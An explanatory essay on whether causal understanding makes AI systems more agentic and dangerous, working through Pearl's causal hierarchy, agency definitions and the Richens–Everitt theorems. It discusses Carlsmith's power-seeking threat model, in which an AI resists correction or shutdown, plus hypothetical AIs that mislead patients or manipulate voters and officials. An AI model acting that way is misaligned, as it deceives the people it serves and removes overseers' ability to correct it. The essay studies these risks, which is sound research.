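# Does better causal understanding make an AI model more agentic and more dangerous?

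## What are causal understanding and agency, and why might one bring the other?

Causal understanding, in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, is the ability to say correctly what would happen if someone changed something, and what would have happened if things had been different. Agency is the degree to which a system steers the world toward some outcomes rather than others. Developers want systems to have causal understanding because a system that mistakes a correlation for a cause can give bad medical advice or break software while repairing it. But knowing what causes what also means knowing how to produce outcomes, including how to get people to do things. Developers therefore face a dilemma, because a system that understands causes well enough to be reliable may also be able to manipulate people. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview of work at the research organisation LawZero, Fornasiere,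 Richardson and colleagues accept both sides of this dilemma, writing that more capable systems make fewer errors and that greater capability brings greater risks.

How serious the dilemma is depends on whether causal understanding and agency can exist separately. They do in some familiar cases. A pharmacology textbook contains a great deal of causal knowledge but can't act on it, and a toddler can influence what a whole household does with very little causal knowledge. These cases don't settle whether the two can be separated in a machine that is both general and competent. Answering that question requires more precise definitions of both terms.

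### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is association, or seeing, which concerns how observing one thing should change a belief about another. A shop that sees a customer buy toothpaste can raise its estimate that the same customer buys floss. It needs only sales records for this and doesn't have to know why the two go together. The next level is intervention, or doing, which ranks higher because it involves changing what one sees. An example is asking what would happen to toothpaste sales if the shop doubled the price. Sales records may mislead here, because past price rises may have coincided with shortages, when customers behaved differently anyway. The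 highest level is counterfactuals, or imagining, which concerns what would have happened if something in the past had been different. For example, would a customer who bought toothpaste at the old price have bought it at twice that price?

Answering questions above the bottom level takes a causal model, which researchers usually draw as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The expression do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to the value x from outside the system. On the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into X, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) states that only the descendants of the altered variable change, so the variables downstream of X respond and those upstream stay as they were.

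A hypothetical drug illustrates the difference. Half of the patients with a disease have a severe case and half have a mild one, and doctors give the drug mostly to those with severe cases.

| Patients | Share taking the drug | Recover without it | Recover with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (half) | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mild (half) | 20% | 80% | 90% |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both severe and mild cases. Suppose the records for 200 patients show only who took the drug and who recovered. The 100 patients who took it were 80 severe cases, of whom 32 recovered, and 20 mild cases, of whom 18 recovered. The 100 who didn't take it were 20 severe cases, of whom 6 recovered, and 80 mild cases, of whom 64 recovered. The records therefore show a recovery rate of 50% with the drug and 70% without it, which makes the drug look harmful.

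As an answer to a question about seeing, this is perfectly correct. Anyone who learns that a stranger took the drug should lower their estimate of his recovery, because he is probably a severe case. It is the wrong answer for a doctor deciding what to prescribe. In the graph, severity has an arrow to the drug and another to recovery, and the drug has its own arrow to recovery. Setting the drug from outside deletes the arrow from severity to the drug. If all 200 patients take it, 40 severe and 90 mild patients recover, which is 65%; if none do, 30 and 80 recover, which is 55%. With x for the drug, y for recovery and z for severity, the two calculations are

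$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$

$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$

and the whole difference lies in the last factor. Seeing weights the groups by how common they are among people who took the drug, doing by how common they are among everybody.

The correction works only because the graph is right. Suppose instead that the drug makes the disease severe, so that the arrow runs from drug to severity. The same 200 records would fit this graph, but no outside factor would confuse the comparison, and 50% against 70% would be the true effect of prescribing. The same data can therefore support opposite advice, depending on the graph. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, makes this point when it says that distributions on one level underdetermine those above.

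The same gap exists between doing and imagining. Suppose a severe patient took the drug and recovered, and we want to know whether he would have recovered without it. Of 100 severe patients, 40 recover with the drug and 30 without it. If the 30 who would recover without the drug are all among the 40 who would recover with it, three in four of those 40 would have recovered anyway. If the drug instead saves 40 people and harms a different 30, none of the 40 would have. A perfect trial would give the same two percentages in both cases, so the chance that this patient would have recovered anyway could be anywhere from 0 to 75% until we learn more about how the drug works. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states the general rule that a model at a higher level can answer every question from the level below, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

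The middle level suggests a link between causation and agency because it is about action. In the standard example, a person with a headache asks whether aspirin will cure it because she is deciding whether to take some. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs the levels with branches of machine learning. It pairs seeing with supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a program fits patterns in data, and doing with multi-armed bandits, programs that repeatedly pick an option and observe the reward. An actor therefore needs interventional knowledge, but someone can have that knowledge without being an actor. For example, a statistician can work out 65% and 55% without caring whether any patient recovers.

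### What agency consists of

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that agents observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the three pillars.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only show a number, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Bengio and colleagues' example of the lowest level of affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world at all.

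Goal-directedness means favouring some outcomes over others and choosing outputs accordingly. A chess engine is goal-directed because it selects moves that win. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate how fine the distinction is with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. A classifier trained only to match the observed frequencies has no goal in their sense, but it has a slight preference if its developers count errors on one class double. By the same reasoning, a language model that only reproduces the distribution of human text has no goal of its own. Developers can easily give it one through reinforcement learning (training by reward) or through a scaffold, the ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs.

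Intelligence covers learning, memory, and reasoning from what one knows, so it includes causal understanding. Improving a system's grasp of causes strengthens this pillar and, on the face of it, leaves the other two unchanged. Nobody in this literature offers a formula, but the pillars seem to combine more like a product than a sum. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one pillar cuts the risk substantially. By the same reasoning, extra causal understanding should matter little in a system with no means of acting and no preferences, and a lot in one with wide powers and firm goals.

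This separation has a weakness, which appears in its advocates' own work. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system confined to an isolated computer still has some affordances, because people read what it writes, and that skills such as persuasion and hacking give it a wider range of real-world actions. How much a text can accomplish depends on how well the system that wrote it predicts the reader. A designer can therefore hold the output channel constant while the affordances grow with the system's understanding of the reader. Other definitions of agency make this clearer. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk, describes agency as a profile over autonomy, generality, goal complexity and causal efficacy, and causal efficacy depends on what a system can bring about.

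Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, link the two subjects more closely. They define an agent as a goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world, and they consider agency itself a causal concept because the system's goals cause its behaviour. They say intention, harm and manipulation are causal concepts too. However, their claim is about the concepts an observer needs, and an observer can describe a wasp in causal terms without assuming that the wasp understands causes.

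They also argue that an agent can adapt to a changed environment much more easily if it has a causal model of that environment. Suppose a second hospital gives the drug to 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones. Now 80% of those who take it recover, against 40% of those who do not. A system that had memorised the first hospital's recovery rates of 50% and 70% would be wrong about both groups, but one with the right causal graph would still correctly predict that prescribing the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points. Anyone who wants an agent to cope with such a distribution shift (a change between training conditions and present ones) therefore has a motive to give it causal understanding, even if doing so is dangerous.

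### When the ingredients are dangerous together

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known account of those dangers. It gives three conditions. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent reasonably accurately the causal effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

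Strategic awareness is causal understanding of one particular subject, the effects of gaining and keeping power. His test is whether a system could say, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. Both are questions about interventions. He also requires that the system use the answers in making its plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it produces the plan to further some objective of its own. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does plan, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

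Carlsmith worries about AI systems that combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. If such a system had a faulty objective, it might resist correction, because power helps with almost any objective. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, by contrast, is passive. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. These are one person's estimates, admittedly unstable, and they depend on a chain of six premises, so the structure of the argument is more useful here than the numbers. He also allows that an automated economy might rely largely on systems that lack planning or strategic awareness.

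Carlsmith's threat model does not match the three pillars exactly. He allows that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agentic planner, whereas Bengio and colleagues consider a system less of an agent if its affordances are narrow. This matters to anyone who hopes to make a system safe by limiting it to answering questions, because on Carlsmith's definition that limit alone does not rule out internal planning.

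In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour that is driven by planning, and notes that a language model might have the first without the second. He also explains incentives using the example of an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of succeeding, which would mean about $10 million and a life on the run. Her choice depends on how content she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught. Better causal knowledge of the payment system would improve her odds, but it wouldn't directly change how much she minds lying and stealing.

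### Capability and propensity

Researchers who test AI models describe this split in terms of capabilities and propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. Causal understanding is a capability, while goal-directedness is largely a propensity. Affordances are mostly up to whoever deploys the system. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI models has providers consider propensities and affordances as well as capabilities when they search for sources of risk.

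The same misleading output can come from a lack of capability or from a bad propensity. Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient that 50% of people who take the drug recover, compared with 70% of those who don't. Both figures are true. If the chatbot has only associations to go on, this is a mistake that a better causal model would fix. But the chatbot might also have the causal figures, 65% with the drug and 55% without it, and give the other pair because its training rewarded it for talking patients out of the drug. In that case, its causal model lets it choose the misleading figures.

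Measurements so far suggest that capability and propensity vary fairly independently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compares systems with similar capability profiles and finds that differences in propensity, such as how risk-averse they are or how readily they give opinions beyond their knowledge, predict differences in task performance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily language models turn to dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety score and its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. Higher-rated models were therefore only very slightly safer. This is weak evidence about causal understanding, because users' votes are a poor measure of it and the models tested date from 2025. Propensities are also hard to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns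 that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model might do.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that causal understanding makes AI dangerous may mean any of the following.

1. Understanding entails agency: nothing can grasp causes well without being an agent to some degree.
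2. Understanding makes agency easier to obtain: a system that grasps causes need not be an agent, but it is a short step from being one.
3. Understanding makes an existing agent more harmful.

The claim that better causal understanding makes existing agents more dangerous is the easiest of the three to believe, and it doesn't depend on the other two. Causal understanding could help an agent do harm even if it doesn't give goals to systems that lack them. In a personal essay, Shrivastava imagines an agent that understands political and economic systems so well that its small adjustments spread through them undetected. The essay offers no evidence that this is feasible, and it doesn't explain where the agent's goals came from, since the agent has them from the start. The claim also doesn't settle whether total risk rises, because the same understanding prevents blunders, and that benefit has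 to be weighed against the added danger.

Causal understanding would make agency easier to obtain if a good causal model is the hardest part of an agent to build, because whoever has one then needs only to supply a goal and a way to act. Bengio and colleagues, who argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting, concede that a user could turn their own proposed system into an agent by asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. On this view, the danger depends a good deal on who has access to such a system.

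Entailment is the most ambitious of the three, and if it holds, no one can build a machine that understands the world deeply and has no stake in it. One argument for it concerns learning. A critic of the LawZero programme argues, in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without either causal assumptions or actions. But the assumptions might come from people who have already acted, so the system itself might not need to act. Even if it had to act to learn, it would not have to keep acting afterwards. Another argument draws on several theorems that connect competent action with causal models. The best known of them show that a system that already acts well must have a causal model, but entailment needs the converse.

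## Does an agent need a causal model, and does having one make a system an agent?

On one definition, a system must be sensitive to causes to count as an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A falling rock affects whatever it lands on, but it would fall the same way if landing had some other effect. Richens and Everitt (2024), who adopt the definition in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that a firm, by contrast, sets its prices to maximise profit and changes them when supply or demand changes.

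Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a test. They draw a causal graph of the system and its surroundings, and add a second variable for each variable's mechanism, the rule by which its causes produce it. An experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the rule behind the suspected decision changes too. Suppose a hospital program prescribes a drug, and the experimenter swaps the drug for one that slows recovery. If the program adapts by prescribing less, its prescriptions are a decision aimed at recovery, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as the hospital's income. To find out which, the experimenter cuts the link from recovery to income and repeats the swap. If the program still adapts, it pursues recovery for its own sake.

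This definition requires agents to respond to the consequences of their actions, but it doesn't require them to have a causal model. A program that learns by trial and error would also cut its prescriptions once enough patients had recovered slowly, without needing to predict the effect of a change it hadn't tried. The definition also doesn't make everything that understands causes an agent. A weather forecaster revises its forecasts when the climate changes, so it is sensitive to how the world works. But it would count as an agent only if it also changed its forecasts in response to the effects of the forecasts themselves.

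### The theorems of Richens and Everitt

The idea that good control requires a model is old. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and Everitt note that the result they proved was weaker than the title. It showed that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and a regulator that does the same thing in every state could qualify. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991. He held that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues concede that his view has largely proved right, since systems with no explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. It remains open whether such systems have learned a model implicitly.

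Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment, picks one option and receives a payoff that depends on the option and the state of the environment. They draw the task as a causal influence diagram, which is the environment's causal graph with added nodes for the decision and the payoff. They then change the environment through local interventions, each of which alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. An intervention might fix the variable at some value, add a constant to it, or flip yes to no. (Defining a rule that did depend on other variables would require assuming which way the causal arrows run.) A change can also be a mixture of several local interventions, one of which is picked at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred and has to choose well without practising in the new conditions.

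They make two assumptions about the task. The first is that no single policy is best in every possible environment, because an agent could then do well without learning anything. The second, which matters a great deal for questions about agency, is that the agent's decision does not affect the payoff by changing the environment.

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that always chooses optimally. For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's choices under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are tasks whose numbers happen to make a variable's influence undetectable from those choices. For example, if a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average, an agent that maximises the average will ignore that variable, so the agent's choices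 will reveal nothing about it.

Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. If the agent's regret stays below some bound δ under every change, its choices determine an approximate causal model, and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. The approximate graph may lack arrows for weak effects but contains no false arrows. Theorem 3 states the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can work out the optimal choices for any payoff that depends on the modelled variables. A slightly inaccurate model causes a proportionally small amount of regret.

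Richens and Everitt illustrate the results with a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a treatment that cures certain diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, so to keep judging their risk well she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system with the same skill would need the same knowledge. The theorems apply only to systems that keep performing well under a very wide range of changes, so narrower skills may not require such knowledge. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein structures accurately, but researchers who examined it found that it hadn't improved anyone's understanding of how proteins fold.

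### Reading a causal model off a series of bets

A small case shows how an agent's choices can give away a causal model. Let X be whether a café's sign is lit and Y whether the café is busy, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An agent bets on whether Y = 1 and scores one point if it is right. An experimenter who sees only the bets wants to know what lighting the sign does. She announces a lottery. With probability q, someone lights the sign and lets the evening take its course. Otherwise someone shuts the doors to customers, which sets Y to 0. The chance of a busy café is then q times P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), and a good agent bets on "busy" when this product is above one half and on "not busy" when it is below. At the point where the agent switches its bet,

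$q \cdot P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5$

The experimenter tries different values of q. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, she can calculate the effect of an intervention, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, without looking at the café.

Next she repeats the procedure with the sign turned off. If evenings are usually quiet with the sign off, "not busy" is the better answer in both branches of the lottery, so the agent never switches. She therefore has to change the alternative branch so that it sets Y to 1, perhaps by sending in a coach party. Suppose the agent now switches at q = 5/7. The chance of a quiet evening with the sign off is then 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.3. This differs from the 0.8 she found with the sign on, so the sign affects trade.

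The café's records could not have settled this because, like the drug records earlier, they fit more than one graph. Suppose the sign is lit on half of all evenings, and the café is busy on 80% of those evenings and 30% of the others, so it is busy on 55% of evenings overall. The sign might draw customers, or the staff might light it when the café is already busy. In the second case, lighting the sign by hand would not change how busy the café is.

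| Explanation of the records | Busy if someone lights the sign | Bet switches at | Busy if someone turns it off | Bet switches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign draws customers | 80% | q = 0.625 | 30% | q = 0.714 |
| Staff light the sign when it is busy | 55% | q = 0.909 | 55% | q = 0.909 |

An agent that had learned only the records could not tell which row it was in. Suppose someone lights the sign with probability 0.75 and otherwise shuts the doors. If the sign draws customers, the probability of "busy" is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the agent should bet on "busy". If the staff respond to trade, the probability is 0.75 × 0.55, or about 0.41, and it should bet on "not busy". To bet well in every such lottery, the agent must have got the direction of the arrow from something other than the records.

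In the version Richens and Everitt work through, the payoff depends on both variables, so the same procedure also measures how changing Y affects X. With more variables, the method starts with the direct causes of the payoff and works backwards, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next ones.

An imperfect agent may not switch bets at exactly the right point. If its regret can be as high as 0.1 points per bet, it may choose either bet whenever their expected scores differ by no more than 0.1. For a true probability of 0.8, this happens when q is between 0.5625 and 0.6875, so the experimenter's estimate could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Halving the regret roughly halves the error, narrowing the range to 0.76 to 0.84. Estimates this rough still separate 0.8 from 0.3, but they would miss an effect of two or three percentage points, which is why the graph in Theorem 2 leaves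 out weak arrows.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which might affect the other. Even when they allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions, the method found the right causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with about half for random guessing. They computed the agents' decisions from the true model rather than training the agents, taking the optimal decision unless both decisions met the regret bound, in which case they chose at random. The result therefore shows that the method can recover the causal structure from imperfect choices, but not that any existing AI system chooses well enough, under enough different changes, for the theorems to apply.

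### Is there a model inside the agent?

The experimenter can recover a causal model from the agent's bets, but the agent may not have consulted one when it placed them. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes this objection. Its author thinks the term "world model" in the paper's title is misleading, because having a world model depends on internal structure and the theorems concern only behaviour. The post compares the theorems with one by von Neumann and Morgenstern in decision theory. If someone's bets satisfy certain axioms, an observer can reconstruct a utility function from them, but it doesn't follow that the person has such a function in her head and maximises it.

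The objection seems right, and Richens and colleagues concede the same point about their later theorem. It matters for anyone who wants to inspect or remove a system's causal knowledge, since there may be no separate component to find. It matters less for the question of danger, because an agent that behaves under every change as though it knew what draws people into a café can exploit that knowledge even if it doesn't store it in a recognisable form.

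Richens and Everitt cite some evidence from inside a trained network. Li and colleagues trained a GPT model, a type of language model, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the network developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when the new position was not in the training data. The network evidently uses its representation, though a board position is much simpler than the causal structure of a hospital or a market.

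Another objection in the post is that the agent learns of each intervention directly, whereas a real agent has to notice changes through its senses. Richens and Everitt anticipate this. An agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so any knowledge needed for announced changes is also needed for unannounced ones. The reply is valid, but it doesn't make the condition easier to meet. In the café, an agent that knew neither q nor what had happened to the sign could not keep its regret low in every lottery, however well it understood the trade.

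### Why a causal model does not make an agent

Theorems 1 and 2 show that competent choice requires a causal model. Theorem 3 shows that a system with the model can choose well, but only if someone supplies a payoff and some procedure computes the expected payoff of each option and picks the largest. It therefore doesn't show that having a causal model is enough to make a system an agent. The café's causal model implies that lighting the sign raises the chance of a busy evening from 30% to 80%. Using the same model, an owner who wants trade will light the sign, and a waiter who wants an early night will leave it off. Theorem 3 holds for any payoff, including the exact opposite of a given one, so the model doesn't determine which payoff a system pursues.

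Richens and colleagues describe how an environment, a goal, and a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) are related. Planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their result recovers the model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so a system with only a causal model can't use them to derive a goal or a policy.

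In a causal POMDP, the causal model makes it possible to plan under distribution shifts, but someone has to add the planner and its objective. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard description of a series of decisions by an agent that sees only part of the world's state. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents the shifts as interventions on the causal model. The planner maintains a joint estimate of the current state and the shift that has occurred, and uses it to look for actions with high expected value. The paper proves that the value function keeps the shape that standard planning algorithms exploit, so those algorithms still work.

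A system can have a causal model without having a policy, even though Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The equivalence means that someone could calculate either from the other. A road map and a complete table of quickest routes are similar, in that they contain much the same information and a person could compile either from the other, but neither can act on it. The Othello network is a modest real example. It represents the board well enough to respond correctly when someone alters it, although its training rewarded predicting legal moves and did not reward winning.

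Theorem 3 supports the weaker claim that causal understanding makes agency easier to obtain. A causal model learned for one purpose will serve any other purpose in the same environment without further data. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how narrow training sometimes produces general competence. It also means that an agent trained to pursue a harmless goal under widely varying conditions acquires information that would serve a harmful goal equally well. How much work it takes to add a new goal and a loop that picks actions is a separate engineering question.

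The theorems also give a reason not to try to make an agent safe by withholding causal knowledge from it. If low regret under all these changes requires an accurate causal model, an agent without one must do badly under some of them. A developer could accept that weakness in a program that sorts parcels in a single warehouse, but not in one that has to give medical advice in hospitals that are new to it.

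### Decisions that change the world

The word "agent" covers more in these theorems than in ordinary speech. The decision cannot affect the payoff through the environment, so the typical tasks are classification and regression, in which a program predicts a category or a number. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, uses a definition of an agent as anything that maps what it perceives to actions and maximises expected utility, and he notes that image classifiers meet it. Judged by affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, an image classifier has hardly any agency, since all it can do is output a label. The original proof therefore establishes that even a sufficiently robust classifier must have learned a causal model, which supports the view that a system can have deep causal understanding with very little agency.

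The same assumption leaves out manipulation. A recommender system that earns money by changing what its users want affects its payoff through the users' minds, and the assumption excludes every such indirect path. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such tasks, because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. Ceriscioli considers the assumption a serious restriction, since many real applications involve actions that change the environment. His example is a smart sprinkler whose decision affects how wet the lawn is, and therefore its reward.

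Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, remove the restriction. In their worked example, the decision affects X, X may affect Y, and the payoff depends on the decision and on Y. They use the same kind of lottery as in the café. With X fixed at 0, the optimal decision switches at q = 5/7, so the probability that Y = 0 is 0.7. With X fixed at 1, the probability is 0.1, so X does affect Y. (The paper gives the payoff as "D AND Y", but the arithmetic fits an agent that scores by matching its decision to Y.)

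Their method has a gap that is relevant to manipulation. It assumes that the experimenter already knows which variables the decision affects directly, and it doesn't recover the probabilities for those variables. In the example, it reveals how X affects Y but not how strongly the decision affects X. If a system sends messages to a voter, the method could show how the voter's mood affects her vote but not how far a given message shifts her mood, which is what a manipulator would want to know. The system may well have learned this, but the method wouldn't reveal it. The method also requires an agent that always chooses optimally.

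Ceriscioli and Mohan gave a fuller treatment in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (NeurIPS 2025). They prove that an agent that copes with distribution shifts must still have learned a causal model of its environment even when its actions affect that environment. They extend the result to series of decisions under partial observation. They also identify conditions under which a single robust agent is enough to recover the whole causal model and to derive optimal policies for other agents in the same environment. Causal knowledge from one agent can therefore help another with a different task, whether that second agent is benign or harmful. Ceriscioli suggests that an overseer could also extract an agent's causal beliefs to learn which parts of its environment it considers safe to manipulate in pursuit of its goals, and use this to limit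 power-seeking.

### Distant goals and immediate ones

Richens and colleagues study agents that pursue many goals in a world that stays the same, whereas in the 2024 theorems the goal stays fixed and the world changes. The world has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and reach, and each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such series. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and alert him. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best one.

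Suppose P is the true probability that a certain action leads from one given state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\dfrac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$

If P = 0.8 and an agent is half as successful as the best possible one on goals of up to 11 subgoals, the estimate is within about 0.25 of the truth. If the agent does this well on goals of up to 101 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.08. An agent that pursues distant goals with even moderate success must therefore have learned a good deal about how the world responds to its actions. Very rare transitions are an exception, because the *relative* error in their probabilities can remain large.

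The proof again relies on forced choices. The agent receives a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, and its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents they had trained on varying amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. Unlike the simulated agents of 2024, these agents had learned from data, but the environment was tiny.

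Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with only immediate goals, which it must reach with its next action, can be optimal at all of them without its choices revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities. Its choices can reveal which of two actions is more likely to succeed, but not how likely either is. In the café example, bets on a single evening revealed exact probabilities because the experimenter could vary q and so compare the unknown probability with a known one. In a fixed world the experimenter cannot vary q, and only goals that take many steps can serve the same purpose.

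Myopic systems therefore don't generally need a model of the world's dynamics, but systems with distant goals do. The dangerous agents in Carlsmith's argument need one because they make long plans to gain and keep power.

These agents still need less than a full causal model. Suppose a room's temperature and its thermometer reading always change in the same time step. An agent can plan well in this room without knowing which causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with either, but it will go wrong if somebody holds a lit match to the thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They suggest that agents may have a hierarchy like Pearl's, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent could therefore be versatile and harmful in the world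 as it is while misunderstanding some causal relationships.

### Agents that know only part of the world

The theorems assume an agent that is competent at everything, which no real system is. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine what still holds without that assumption. They prove that an agent cannot be uniformly competent if it is less than optimal and its fixed policy depends only on the current state and goal. However lenient the standard, such an agent will fail to meet it on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time.

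Lu and colleagues' probe gives the agent n attempts at a transition and a choice between two goals, exactly r successes or exactly r + 1. Suppose there are ten attempts and the true chance of success is 0.8. Eight successes are the most likely result, so a perfect agent prefers eight to either seven or nine. From these choices, the method estimates the probability as 8.5/11, or about 0.77. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on such goals, Lu and colleagues guarantee an error of at most about 0.08, whereas the general formula of Richens and colleagues allows 0.20. To issue a certificate, however, Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs a reference value for the true probability. It can check whether an agent knows something the overseer already knows, so it is less useful when the agent knows more than the overseer.

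Real systems fit this picture of patchy knowledge better. Lu and colleagues observe that success at a web task often depends on one critical step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and that an agent can succeed even if its model of everything irrelevant to its route is completely wrong. The same should hold for harmful tasks. A system trying to get an official to sign a document needs to understand that official but can be mistaken about the rest of the government. So a harmful agent needs only the causal knowledge its plan relies on, even though a robust general agent must understand its world broadly.

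*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) addresses the complaint that real agents aren't told when their environment changes. The agent in the paper sees only its own history and keeps some of it in memory. Imagine two hospitals with identical consulting rooms, where the same drug helps patients in one and harms them in the other. A program that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach the two rooms with different memory contents, because otherwise it would prescribe the same way in each. The paper's theorem limits how much those contents can overlap. Suppose every good policy passes through the consulting room, a wrong prescription loses ten points, and the program loses at most one point on average. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, the distributions of memory contents in the two hospitals can then overlap by at most a fifth.

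A single bit identifying the hospital would satisfy that requirement, but it is not a causal model. Yamin and colleagues therefore need further conditions to show that the environment's dynamics can be decoded from the agent's memory. The memory must contain enough information to predict the value of each action for a family of additional goals, which they design to test predictions one step ahead. An agent that only has to distinguish a few environments can thus manage with a label for each and a fixed response to it. As the range of goals and changes widens, storing a separate response for every case becomes impractical, and a causal model becomes more efficient.

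All of these results assume an agent that is already competent and do not explain how it became so. Richens and Everitt do conclude, however, that no learning method can produce a robust agent from data that leave the relevant causal structure undetermined. The café's records leave it undetermined, so an agent with only these records could not learn to bet well in every lottery.

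## Can a system learn causes without acting on the world?

If a system can learn causes only by running experiments, nobody can build one that understands the world without also letting it act. Its builders would have to give it actions, such as prescribing a drug or changing a price, and some basis for choosing among them, since most possible experiments are a waste of time. The system would then have affordances and something like a goal before anyone had put it to use. The theorems of Richens and Everitt don't settle whether a system must run its own experiments, because they leave open who has to supply the data that reveal the causal structure.

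### What observation leaves open

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that for almost every causal model, complete information at one of Pearl's levels fails to settle some questions at the level above. They call this the causal hierarchy theorem. A causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing. For every causal model, another model produces exactly the same observations but gives a different answer to at least one question about interventions.

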